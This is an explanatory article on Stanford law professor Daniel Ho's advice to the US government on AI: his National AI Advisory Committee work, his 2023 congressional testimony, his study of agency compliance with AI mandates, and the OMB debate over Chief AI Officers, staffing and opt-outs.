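# Daniel Ho's advice to the US government on AI: the National AI Advisory Committee and testimony to Congress

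## Ho's posts, the advisory committee and the two hearings

Daniel E. Ho is a professor of law at Stanford University who advised the US government on artificial intelligence (AI) in the first half of the 2020s. In April 2022 the Secretary of Commerce appointed him to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the President, and in 2023 he testified on AI to a Senate committee and a House subcommittee. Most of his recommendations concerned the government itself. He argued that each federal agency needs a senior official in charge of AI, and that agencies need staff, computing power and workable rules to use AI well. He also wanted the government to evaluate AI systems and collect reports of the harm they cause, and he argued against requiring developers to obtain a license.

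Advice of this kind could take effect quickly. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so presidents set policy for the agencies by executive order, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sent agencies memos on how to carry out the orders. But a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023, between Ho's two hearings, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

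### A law professor who works with agencies

Ho has a law degree from Yale and a doctorate in political science from Harvard. According to Stanford University, he is a professor of law and of political science, with a secondary ("courtesy") appointment in computer science. He writes about administrative law (the law governing how agencies make and apply rules), regulatory policy and discrimination.

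Ho has also directed Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) since 2018, according to *Daniel E. Ho*, his entry in Justia's directory of lawyers. RegLab works with government agencies to design and evaluate programs, policies and technologies. By the time he was appointed to NAIAC, its partners included the Internal Revenue Service, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Labor, as Stanford Law School reported in *Stanford's Daniel Ho Appointed as Advisor* (2022). Later projects listed in Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho* include an AI model that helped Santa Clara County find racially restrictive clauses in decades of property records, and work with San Francisco's City Attorney to find old and redundant sections of the municipal code.

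Ho held two other federal posts while he was on the committee. He was a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends improvements, and he co-wrote a 122-page report for it on federal agencies' use of AI. He was also Senior Advisor on Responsible AI at the Department of Labor. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho*, a biography from 2024, lists him in both posts and on NAIAC at the same time, so for a time he was advising the White House on how agencies should handle AI while also advising one of those agencies. Stanford now describes all three roles in the past tense. His current government work is in California, where he serves on the Gubernatorial Innovation Council and the Emerging Technology Accelerator.

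The other relevant Stanford body is the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which four scholars founded in 2019. HAI funds research across the university and has a policy arm, which runs a "boot camp" on AI for congressional staff, produces the annual AI Index and publishes policy briefs. Its scholars also answer federal agencies' requests for comment. In December 2019 HAI made Ho an associate director with a particular focus on dealings with policymakers and governments (*HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors*, 2019). Four years later Stanford HAI (2023) credited his research with taking the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers outside large companies computing power and data, "from concept to a proposal before Congress". HAI was thanking a departing director, so its praise may be generous, but Ho did co-write an early white paper on the idea.

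Ho's title at HAI differs between his two testimonies. He was an associate director when he testified in May 2023. On 7 November 2023 HAI announced that he and two colleagues were giving up that post to become senior fellows, so his December testimony lists him only as "Senior Fellow". He later became an associate director again. HAI called him a senior fellow in June 2025 and an associate director in July 2026, and Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* listed him among the associate directors as of November 2026. He probably returned to the post as part of the reorganization in which Stanford merged HAI with its data science initiative in May 2026, which Stanford HAI announced in *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). The initiative's founder became an associate director as part of the merger. Ho's biography, as of the month before the merger, mentions only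 the senior fellowship.

### How the committee worked

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the yearly defense bill. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the members after consulting the White House science office, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, administers the committee. The act gave the committee 13 subjects, which NAIAC (2023) reprinted in its first formal report, the Year 1 report. They include American competitiveness, the state of the science ("including progress toward artificial general intelligence"), government operations, legal accountability and the needs of rural communities.

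The department called for nominations in September 2021 and had 487 by the deadline. The act required at least nine members, and Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed 27. Going by the affiliations in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, of April 2022, they divide roughly like this:

| Background | Members | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Workday |
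| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, University of California, San Diego |
| Nonprofits, labor and trade groups | 8 | AFL-CIO (the union federation), AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, BSA (a software trade association), Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |

Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI governance, took the chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair.

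So companies that build or sell AI held the largest block of seats on a body advising the President on AI. The usual federal safeguards applied. Members served three-year terms without pay as "special government employees", a status that brings part-time advisers under federal ethics law. Each had to pass a security and conflict-of-interest review, file a financial disclosure and certify that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. Members also had to stay out of the discussion and vote on any matter in which they, a close relative or their employer had a financial interest, unless an exception applied or the government granted a waiver.

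Rules like these deal with money at stake in a particular matter. They can do little about the outlook people bring from their jobs, which some members thought was a problem. In a joint statement at the back of the Year 1 report, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale argued that the United States should put civil and human rights "over corporate concerns", and that the report did too little to build on a framework of rights. Universities, as well as companies, had something to gain, since the same report backed the national research resource, which universities would use.

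The committee met in public three times in its first year, beginning on 4 May 2022, and HAI and Stanford Law School were among its hosts. Most of the writing, however, took place in five working groups, which heard from officials and outside experts and drafted texts for the whole committee to debate. NAIAC lists Ho in two of them:

- Leadership in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, under Victoria Espinel of BSA, looked at how to assess, evaluate and govern AI systems in both the public and the private sector.
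- U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness, under Yll Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, looked at how the government organizes and coordinates its own AI work, and at laws that get in the way.

The second group's brief included the workings of the federal government, which is Ho's field, although its title suggests a focus on rivalry with China. Apart from the chair and vice chair, who belonged to every group because of their positions, only Ho, Espinel and Paula Goldman of Salesforce sat on both groups. Ho was therefore entitled to attend when members drafted material on most of the questions that he took to Congress.

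The Year 1 report came out in May 2023 with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Interest in AI had risen sharply with the public release of large language models, and a yearly report was too slow, so the committee afterward rearranged its working groups, held public sessions nearly every month and issued short papers on single subjects. By April 2024 Ho was co-chairing the Safety, Trust, and Rights group with Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, and Christina Montgomery of IBM, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). The group's other members were Goldman, O'Sullivan and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft.

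That group's agenda covered methods for making AI safe, the work of the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, and the tools, such as audits, that outsiders would need to hold AI systems to account. The group also took up a problem closer to Ho's research on discrimination. An agency needs data on race and gender to find out whether its programs treat racial groups or women unequally, but collecting that data puts privacy at risk. In May 2024 the full committee adopted a recommendation on this conflict between privacy and civil rights work in government. The recommendation very likely began in Ho's group, though the committee published it as its own.

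### Crediting Ho with the committee's words

Ho served on NAIAC with some two dozen other members, and the committee warned against reading its papers as any one member's views. It presented the Year 1 report as the consensus of the full committee, but added that the text "does not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each individual Committee member". A member could have argued for a passage, disliked it or merely accepted it. Ten members signed individual or joint statements at the back of the report, but Ho was not one of them.

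The clearest sign of Ho's influence on the committee is that it cited a white paper he had written with Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui, in an appendix on agencies that had ignored earlier AI mandates. The committee also thanked both co-authors in its acknowledgments. Ho's membership of a working group is weaker evidence, since it shows only that he had a chance to shape a text. Where he made the same point as the committee in his testimony or published research, it is clear that he agreed with the committee, but not that he wrote its text.

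The papers also differ in status. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the committee's output up to January 2025, with 19 sets of recommendations in one group and 14 "non-decisional" documents in another. The Year 1 report is in the second group even though it recommends 24 actions, so the label is a poor guide to how much the committee asked of the government in a paper.

### The hearings of May and December 2023

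Ho's first hearing was on 16 May 2023, the same month as the Year 1 report, before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees how federal agencies operate. In *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security*, Ho (2023) urged Congress to use AI to modernize federal programs while protecting civil rights.

The second hearing was on 6 December 2023, before the House Oversight Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation. Biden's executive order on AI, issued five weeks earlier, had given agencies instructions to carry out. Ho (2023), in *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the House Oversight and Accountability*, recommended six actions, among them hiring more people with AI skills, paying for public AI research and setting up a mandated system for reporting harm from AI. Democrats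 controlled the Senate that year and Republicans the House, so he testified before panels led by both parties.

Ho did not testify on the committee's behalf at either hearing. NAIAC's rules required members who mentioned the committee while speaking in a personal capacity to add that their views were their own and not those of NAIAC, NIST or the Commerce Department. Stanford HAI wrote in November 2023 that he had spent hours testifying "on HAI's behalf".

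The distinction had some substance. In November 2023 NAIAC recommended that the government *pilot* a system through which developers and users could report harmful events. A few weeks later Ho went further and proposed a mandated system to the House subcommittee. He was speaking for himself, so he did not have to find wording that people from Google, the AFL-CIO and some twenty other organizations could all accept.

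Ho does not seem to have testified to Congress on AI again, although the evidence is thin. His HAI profile lists no testimony from September 2024 to November 2026. In those years he addressed the federal government through written comments, submitted jointly with Stanford colleagues. They wrote to the AI Safety Institute in September 2024 and to the White House science office twice in 2025, in March on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan and in December on scientific research.

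### The committee after January 2025

Zoë Baird left the committee in October 2022 for a job at the Commerce Department, and by May 2024 the membership was down to 23. Raimondo added four members in September 2024, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). The first members' terms were due to end three months after the change of president in January 2025. Members could serve a second consecutive term if the Secretary wished, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, but that decision now lay with the new administration.

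On 28 January 2025, eight days after the inauguration, the committee voted for a draft report to the Trump administration with recommendations in ten areas. One stated purpose was to open a dialogue with the administration's AI officials. *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists American competitiveness and innovation as the first of the report's overarching priorities.

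NAIAC still formally exists. The Commerce Department closed 14 of its advisory committees in February 2025 and four more that September, but its *Federal Advisory Committees* does not mark NAIAC as terminated. This is probably because NAIAC is based on an act of Congress, while the 14 committees closed in February were discretionary.

The committee shows little sign of activity, however. In July 2026 NIST had no meetings scheduled, and anyone who wanted the members' names had to write to ask for them, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. The agency was still inviting nominations and said that members might advise on subjects in the AI Action Plan. Ho's term would have ended around April 2025 unless the new Secretary renewed it, and by April 2026 he was describing his service on the committee as over.

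## Putting a senior official in charge of AI at each agency

Ho based his case for a Chief AI Officer, a senior official responsible for an agency's use and oversight of AI, on a tally of the federal government's compliance with three existing laws on AI. He and two colleagues, Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui, did the tally in the fall of 2022. For most of the requirements, they could not tell whether the government had complied. They first published the results on 20 December 2022 in a Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*. The following August, they presented the work at an academic conference on AI and ethics in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023).

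Two of the three laws were executive orders from President Trump's first term, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI and a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. Congress passed the third, the AI in Government Act of 2020, to give agencies guidance and resources for using AI.

### What Lawrence, Cui and Ho counted

The three researchers read the texts line by line and found all 45 instructions to federal bodies. Between late October and mid-November 2022 they searched public sources for signs that someone had carried each one out. Where an instruction was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

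| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Could not be confirmed | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts follow from the percentages that Lawrence and colleagues give. In the text, they give the implemented total as 11, which would leave one requirement unaccounted for, and the conference version has two column headings swapped.

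The government did worst on the act of Congress, missing all four of its deadlines. OMB had to give agencies guidance on using and buying AI by October 2021. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, had until July 2022 to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. In May 2023 Ho told senators that the estimate had still not appeared.

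The researchers then examined two duties that applied to many agencies. One came from the 2019 order, which told agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan describing their legal authority over AI, the information they collected about it and any rules they intended to write. OMB wanted the plans by May 2021. By November 2022 the researchers could find five, from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the foreign aid agency USAID. That left 36 of 41 agencies, or 88 percent, without a published plan, including the Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of aircraft and cars. The five plans also varied widely. Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions, while the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section.

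The 88 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The order did not list the agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee, they got no answer. They made their own list of 41 agencies, which they described as "likely subject" to the rule. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) left out that qualification and said that 88 percent of agencies had failed to submit plans. Some agencies may also have written a plan and sent it to OMB without posting it, which would still have broken the rules because OMB required both.

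The second duty was to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of the agency's AI applications. The 2020 order required one every year from nearly all civilian agencies, with the first due by March 2022. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 (76 percent) had none. Many of those are small and may have had no AI to list, so Lawrence and colleagues also looked at narrower groups. Among the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 62 percent had no inventory. Among 49 that Ho's earlier co-written report for the Administrative Conference had found using or trying out AI, the share was 47 percent. This last figure is the best evidence of noncompliance, although a few of the 49 may have dropped their tools since 2019 or had only uses exempt from disclosure.

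The published inventories had gaps too. Customs and Border Protection runs a public website about the facial recognition system it uses on travelers, but the system was missing from its parent department's list. At the Commerce Department, the weather and oceans agency NOAA supplied 36 of the 49 entries. Offices probably differed on what counted as AI, or some never replied, since NOAA is unlikely to have had nearly three-quarters of the department's AI.

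A search of public documents is good evidence on plans and inventories, because agencies were required to publish them. It is weaker evidence on instructions such as considering AI when drawing up a budget, which an agency can follow without leaving a public record. Agencies may therefore have met some of the 26 requirements that the study could not confirm. Agencies also miss deadlines on other subjects, and the study has no baseline for comparison. The researchers acknowledged that they had few comparable studies.

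The researchers blamed the poor results on a shortage of technical staff, a lack of committed leaders and vague instructions. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, and nobody compared agencies that had a senior AI official with agencies that did not. The researchers acknowledged other possible explanations, including that officials put little effort into an order signed by a president about to leave office. A senior official also would not solve every problem they found. For example, if an order fails to say which agencies it covers, the people who write the orders have to fix that.

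The paper records no formal reply from the White House. After the white paper came out, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, responded by posting an inventory or explaining that they had nothing to list. Nearly all the agencies known to have published an inventory late were subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act, which gives OMB more authority over their financial management. Lawrence and colleagues took this as a hint that White House pressure works. It may equally reflect the agencies' size, since the act covers most of the largest ones.

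### How the committee used the study

NAIAC made the white paper the main evidence for one of its 14 objectives, on AI leadership in federal agencies. It cited the paper in at least four footnotes of the Year 1 report and wrote that it "reveals the importance of senior leadership and strategic planning". That wording is too strong, because the researchers had found that documents were missing, and weak leadership was part of their explanation.

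The committee had a better argument in the wording of the existing rules. The 2020 order told each agency to name the officials who would coordinate its AI work, but did not set their rank, so an agency could hand the job to someone junior with no power to decide anything. Congress had been firmer about data. The Evidence Act of 2018 made each agency name a Chief Data Officer, an Evaluation Officer and a Statistical Officer, and OMB followed up with a memo on who should hold these posts and what they should do. NAIAC wanted the same arrangement for AI, and recommended five steps:

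1. Map who is in charge of AI at each agency and in the White House, down to a named point of contact.
2. Appoint a senior official for AI at each agency, with enough staff and authority to do the job.
3. Revive OMB's meetings of deputy secretaries, if they had lapsed, and put AI on the agenda.
4. Write an AI strategy for each agency, covering pilot projects, civil rights and checks on what vendors claim.
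5. Build safeguards into the way agencies develop and buy AI, beginning with the question of whether AI is the right tool at all.

The official in the second step would have two conflicting jobs. One was to promote AI by running pilots and removing internal obstacles. The other was to enforce the legal requirements and decide whether a tool was suitable at all. The committee saw this as a reason to appoint someone senior. It did not discuss what would happen if an official whose success depended on adoption had to reject a system.

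NAIAC suggested that the President put the plan into effect with an executive order, followed by a memo from OMB like the one it issued for the Evidence Act. The rule would cover at least the cabinet departments and the agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act. An agency could create a new post or give the duties to its chief technology officer or its chief information officer (CIO), who runs its computer systems.

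Ho made the same case to the Senate that month, but he asked Congress to empower Chief AI Officers, using the Evidence Act as a model, whereas NAIAC had asked the President. A post created by statute is harder for the next administration to remove. In a footnote, Ho credited the recommendation to the Year 1 report, which had relied on his study, so both proposals drew on the same research.

NAIAC also thought the White House was poorly organized for AI. The National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had made responsible for coordinating agencies, had been without a director since August 2022 and had mostly run on the equivalent of three full-time staff on loan from elsewhere. The committee asked for a director and at least six full-time employees. It also wanted the President to:

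- fill the post of US Chief Technology Officer, vacant throughout the administration;
- create a Chief Responsible AI Officer to press agencies to follow the principles for trustworthy AI;
- set up an Emerging Technology Council of cabinet members, perhaps under the Vice President, to deal with civil rights, the economy and national security together.

A smaller recommendation has a clearer link to Ho. NAIAC called on the National Science Foundation and the State Department to set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute, where the United States and like-minded countries would do research together. HAI had already proposed the institute in a paper that Ho co-wrote. In December 2023, a congressman asked Ho about China's use of technology abroad. Ho brought up the institute and said that NAIAC had endorsed it, but did not mention his own part in the idea, according to the transcript in the House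 Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024).

### Connolly asks who the officer reports to

By the December hearing, Biden had signed his executive order and OMB had published a draft memo requiring Chief AI Officers. A Stanford tracker described in HAI's *By the Numbers* listed 150 requirements in the order, more than three times as many as in the three earlier laws. In his written testimony, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Ho (2023) asked Congress to support the officers and a new White House AI Council, and to give agencies enough resources to plan for the long term as well as "put out fires".

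Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whom the new officers would report to. Ho began to describe the fragmentation his study had found inside agencies. Connolly interrupted to say that "org charts matter" and asked whether the AI officer shouldn't report to the agency's CIO. Ho replied that it depended on the CIO's resources.

Connolly was not satisfied, and told Ho to think about it when he got back to Stanford. Connolly had helped write an earlier law on federal information technology, and recalled that about 250 people in 24 agencies held the title of CIO at the time. No private company would tolerate that, he said. He feared that separate chiefs for cybersecurity, computing and AI would divide responsibility again, and he wanted comparable titles and duties across the government. Ho agreed with him about that.

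The challenge was fair, because if nobody is clearly in charge, adding another chief can make the problem worse. Ho's answer matched the Year 1 report, which had left both arrangements open. It has some merit, since a CIO who already struggles to keep old systems running may have little time for AI. But Ho gave no rule for deciding which arrangement an agency should choose. The hearing's index lists written questions to Ho from Connolly and from Nick Langworthy, a Republican member, but the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability printed neither the questions nor any answers with the transcript.

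### The officers under Biden and Trump

OMB issued the final memo on 28 March 2024. Agencies had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who had to be of senior executive rank at the larger agencies. OMB left Connolly's question to the agencies, which could give the title to their CIO or another existing official with enough expertise in AI. The larger agencies also had a year to publish an AI strategy. Lawrence and her colleagues had pointed out that when an agency published nothing, it was unclear whether it had no AI or had ignored the order. The memo removed this ambiguity by requiring each agency to post either a plan for complying or a written statement that it did not use the kinds of AI the memo covered and did not expect to.

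The president signed an order, OMB followed with a memo, and agencies appointed senior officials and wrote strategies, which is close to the sequence NAIAC had proposed. Ho told the subcommittee that the administration had "really learned" from the weak points in earlier orders, citing clearer definitions and having someone in charge at each agency. But he was judging the influence of his own work, and several other factors favored the same changes.

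OMB was already required to send agencies a memo under the AI in Government Act, and Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, pointed out that the draft was more than two years late. Congress had also written the inventory requirement into the defense bill for 2023, before the Year 1 report appeared. The Pentagon already had an AI chief by the previous Congress, when its CIO testified at a House hearing while also serving as the department's interim Chief Digital and AI Officer.

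The White House proposals had even more backers. NAIAC named the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body set up by Congress; two senators; four House members; and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit of Yll Bajraktari, who led one of Ho's working groups. All of them had called for a White House body to coordinate technology policy. Biden set up a White House AI Council, but it had a narrower focus than the Emerging Technology Council NAIAC had proposed.

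OMB would probably have issued a memo covering inventories even if Ho had never written about the subject. The study and the Year 1 report are more likely to have influenced details such as the officer's rank and the rule that an agency without AI must say so. Even for these details, the evidence is limited to Ho's own remark at the hearing and a resemblance between the texts.

The Chief AI Officer role outlasted Biden's order. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the 2024 memo and pressed agencies to adopt AI faster. It kept the role and the inventories, and gave the larger agencies 180 days to publish a strategy. In a redacted email released by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), an agency official summed up the new memo as "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster", and added that the work might need more resources. Trump himself had issued both of the executive orders in the 2022 study,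 which makes the continuity less surprising.

Many agencies seem free to answer Connolly's question as they like. A September 2025 witness list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists Charles Worthington as both Chief Technology Officer and Chief AI Officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Similarly, the government-wide CIO, whose office is in OMB, chaired both the council of agency CIOs and the council of Chief AI Officers, according to the message distributing the April 2025 memos.

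None of this shows how well agencies have complied since. The 2025 memo again required each agency to post a compliance plan or a statement that it had no relevant AI, this time by the end of September 2025. Anyone repeating the 2022 search would therefore know much more clearly what each agency had to post.

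## Staff, computing and workable rules for agencies that use AI

A Chief AI Officer can do little without technical staff, and Ho thought the government had far too few. "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI," he told the Senate committee in May 2023. He raised the same concern in December, when House members asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. In his written Senate testimony, he called hiring the biggest obstacle to agencies using AI, regulating it, and carrying out the recommendations of expert bodies such as NAIAC.

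Ho illustrated the regulatory problem with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices that use AI. An algorithm that works well on one hospital's patients can do much worse at another, and he and his colleagues had found that approvals seemed to rest on data from only a few sites. A regulator without technical staff might not think to ask how many sites the data came from.

### Why AI specialists go elsewhere

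Ho told the Senate that 65 percent of people with doctorates in AI went into industry, 28 percent into academia and less than 2 percent into government. In December he told the House that "fewer than 1%" pursued a career in public service. He cited HAI's AI Index both times, and the two statements are compatible. But doctorates are a narrow measure, since agencies can also hire people with master's degrees or use contractors. The percentages also don't show how many specialists the government needs, and the official estimate of that number was still overdue.

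Taka Ariga, chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also told the Senate committee that the government struggled to hire, manage and keep people with advanced technical skills, according to the news site MeriTalk.

Ho thought low pay was only part of the explanation. He quoted the National Security Commission on AI, which had found that technical people often could not do meaningful work in government. He also described a Stanford doctoral student who gave up on an agency and went back to industry, frustrated by decades-old software and a lack of the advanced chips that AI work requires. That is only one case, but it suggests an agency with poor equipment may lose the people it manages to hire.

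Ho proposed clearer career paths, jobs that match people's expertise, and teams that combine technical staff with people who know the agency's work. He also wanted more partnerships with universities, modeled on those at Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. When millions of veterans returned from the Second World War and threatened to overwhelm those hospitals, the VA brought in medical students and faculty to help care for them. Ho told the House that RegLab and HAI were trying out a similar arrangement for AI.

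A teaching hospital gives medical students patients to treat and doctors to learn from. For the comparison to hold, an agency would have to offer something similar, such as usable data, modern computers and a supervisor who understands the work, and Ho's complaint was partly that agencies are short of these. He was also recommending the kind of work his own lab does.

At the Senate hearing, Lynne Parker, who had run the White House's AI office, suggested that agencies could add staff more quickly by borrowing people from universities and companies through existing exchange and fellowship programs.

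Ho's last proposal on talent concerned immigration. He told the House that visa holders make up 40 percent of science and engineering PhDs in the country. By one estimate, 80 to 90 percent of them stay, but he saw signs that this was changing. Since federal agencies mostly hire citizens, keeping these graduates would help American research and companies sooner than it would help the agencies.

### Contractors, computing power and data

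On 30 November 2023 Ho and five others wrote to OMB about its draft memo on agencies' use of AI. Stanford RegLab (2023) published the letter, whose signatories included Jennifer Pahlka, who had helped found the White House technology team called the US Digital Service, and Gerald Ray, who had spent more than three decades at the Social Security Administration. The signatories hoped most new money for AI would go to the government's own staff, because agencies already relied too heavily on vendors. They also wanted OMB to put as much effort into training existing civil servants as into hiring.

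Kate Goodloe of BSA, the software trade association, took a different view. She told the House subcommittee that agencies should buy commercial products, which BSA's members sell. She said these products fail less often, are easier to update and often cost less than custom-made ones. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agency that buys everything still needs someone who can tell whether a product works.

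Ho criticized agencies for writing long procurement specifications, buying a system once and then merely maintaining it. AI needs repeated testing and adjustment because its performance can change with the people and data it handles. He asked the Senate for more "modular" contracting, in which an agency buys a system in smaller pieces and can assess each one, and pointed to the Defense Department as a model. The letter also recommended that agencies keep the rights to their data, so that changing vendors does not become too expensive, and get enough access to a vendor's system to check it. This access could include the source code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior).

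OMB had already included data rights in its draft memo. It kept them in the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and advised agencies to obtain adequate information about where training data came from. These were only recommendations, and OMB left binding contract rules for later.

That December, Ho co-drafted a second letter, which asked OMB to make open-source code the default when agencies build or buy software, according to Stanford Law School's *Policy Experts from SLS’s RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB*. OMB added a requirement to share custom-made AI code, with exceptions, after several commenters raised the subject.

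Ho's main proposal for computing power was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would also be open to students and small businesses. He considered the government data it would offer more reliable and representative than text taken from the web. Biden's executive order provided for a pilot. The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would authorize the full version at about $400 million a year for six years, or $2.4 billion in all. Ho pointed out that Amazon had put $4 billion into a single company. He asked Congress both to authorize the NAIRR and to appropriate the money, because authorization alone would not fund it.

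His evidence for the public benefit was Landsat, a series of satellites that photograph the Earth. The government made the images free to researchers in 2008, and Ho cited an estimate that this brings $3 billion to $4 billion in benefits a year. This is a good argument for opening up government data, but it is little evidence that subsidized computing would be worth the cost, and computing is what researchers outside the big companies find hardest to afford. The letter suggested that agencies could use the resource too, which would help those with the kind of equipment that drove the doctoral student away.

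### How Social Security used AI on disability appeals

Ho's best example of what technical staff can achieve came from the Social Security Administration, whose judges can hear more than half a million disability appeals a year. In the 1990s the agency began investing in data and software for these cases, and it later used AI for two quite different tasks.

The first was sorting. Adjudicators normally get a mix of cases, each of which may involve a different area of a complicated body of law. In a pilot, the agency used AI to reorder the queue so that adjudicators, who still made the decisions, handled several similar cases in a row. Someone who has just worked through a difficult rule can apply it faster and more reliably to the next case. Ho called this "micro-specialization".

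The agency reported that processing time fell 12 percent and that appeals judges sent 7.5 percent fewer cases back to the attorneys working on them. These are useful gains for a change in the order of work. But the agency was reporting on its own project, and Ho did not tell the senators how many cases the pilot covered or what the agency compared them with. Fewer returned cases also do not prove that more decisions were right, although Ho presented the result as an improvement in accuracy.

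The second task was checking draft decisions. A judge can run a draft through software that looks for about 30 kinds of error, then correct it before issuing the decision. Ho took his description of the tool from a book chapter he had written with Ray and two others, so it comes partly from a former official of the agency.

Social Security was one of the cases in *Government by Algorithm*, the report Ho co-wrote for the Administrative Conference in 2020. Other examples included better search tools for patent examiners and help with long medical records at the Department of Labor. Ho and his co-authors looked at the 142 largest federal agencies and found early work on AI in nearly half of them. That count shows how widely agencies were experimenting, but not how many had tools that worked.

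### The dispute over opting out

Many of these tools support decisions that people still make, and Ho feared that OMB would regulate the tools as if they made the decisions themselves. OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) required agencies to first determine whether a tool was "rights-impacting", meaning that its output served as a basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or access to services. OMB presumed this of any AI that could "meaningfully influence" a decision about government benefits or services. For each rights-impacting tool, the agency had to assess the impact, test for bias, consult affected groups, notify people harmed by a decision, provide human review and let people opt out in favor of a human.

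Ho told the House that letting everyone opt out "does not always make sense". He said the Postal Service uses AI to read handwritten zip codes and would otherwise need thousands of employees just to read digits. But OMB had required an opt-out only "where practicable", a condition Ho left out of his testimony, and hiring thousands of people to read digits is plainly impracticable. The letter had been more careful, calling the Postal Service an extreme example that OMB's wording might cover.

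He also said that humans make mistakes, and that denials of SNAP benefits, the federal food aid once known as food stamps, are "inaccurate 44% of the time". That misdescribes the figure. The Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) reviews cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits. According to its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, FNS counts an error if the decision was wrong, the notice was late or unclear, or the state broke a procedural rule. FNS reported a total error rate of 44 percent for fiscal year 2022. In 2023 the rate was 44.5 percent, but the decision itself was wrong in only 17 percent of cases.

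About one in six is still a bad record, and it supports Ho's point that a human decision is not automatically safe. The problem has lasted, with a total of 43.81 percent in 2024, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). But food benefits were also a poor example because state agencies make these decisions, and OMB's reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), put states' administration of federally funded programs outside the memo's scope.

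The letter made a better case than the testimony. It listed four ways Social Security might use AI on appeals: digitizing documents, searching or summarizing them, ordering the queue and checking drafts. A claimant could hardly opt out of a scanner used several steps into the agency's process. Many benefit programs already had appeals, so a separate appeal against the AI would duplicate them. The draft let a Chief AI Officer exempt a tool after a risk assessment, but the letter said few officials were likely to do so, since anyone who waived a safeguard could be blamed if something went wrong.

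One item on their list is doubtful, because a claimant may lose if a summary leaves out an important diagnosis, even though a judge signed the decision. OMB made a similar point in its reply, saying that summarizing news articles is very different from summarizing veterans' applications for benefits. The risk depends on what an official relies on the tool for, and even a tool used in an internal step can affect the result.

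OMB's final wording came close to several of the letter's requests:

| Issue | OMB's draft, 2023 | The letter's request | OMB's final memo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI in the decision | "a basis" | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Influence that triggers the presumption | "meaningfully influence" | "substantially influence" | "significantly influence" |
| Benefits and services covered | All | "Significant" ones, or a defined high-risk group | "Critical" ones |
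| Appeals | Human review of AI's negative effects | Use existing appeals | Agencies may use existing appeals |
| Opt-out | Where practicable | None for AI deep inside an agency's process | Where practicable, with exemptions and waivers |

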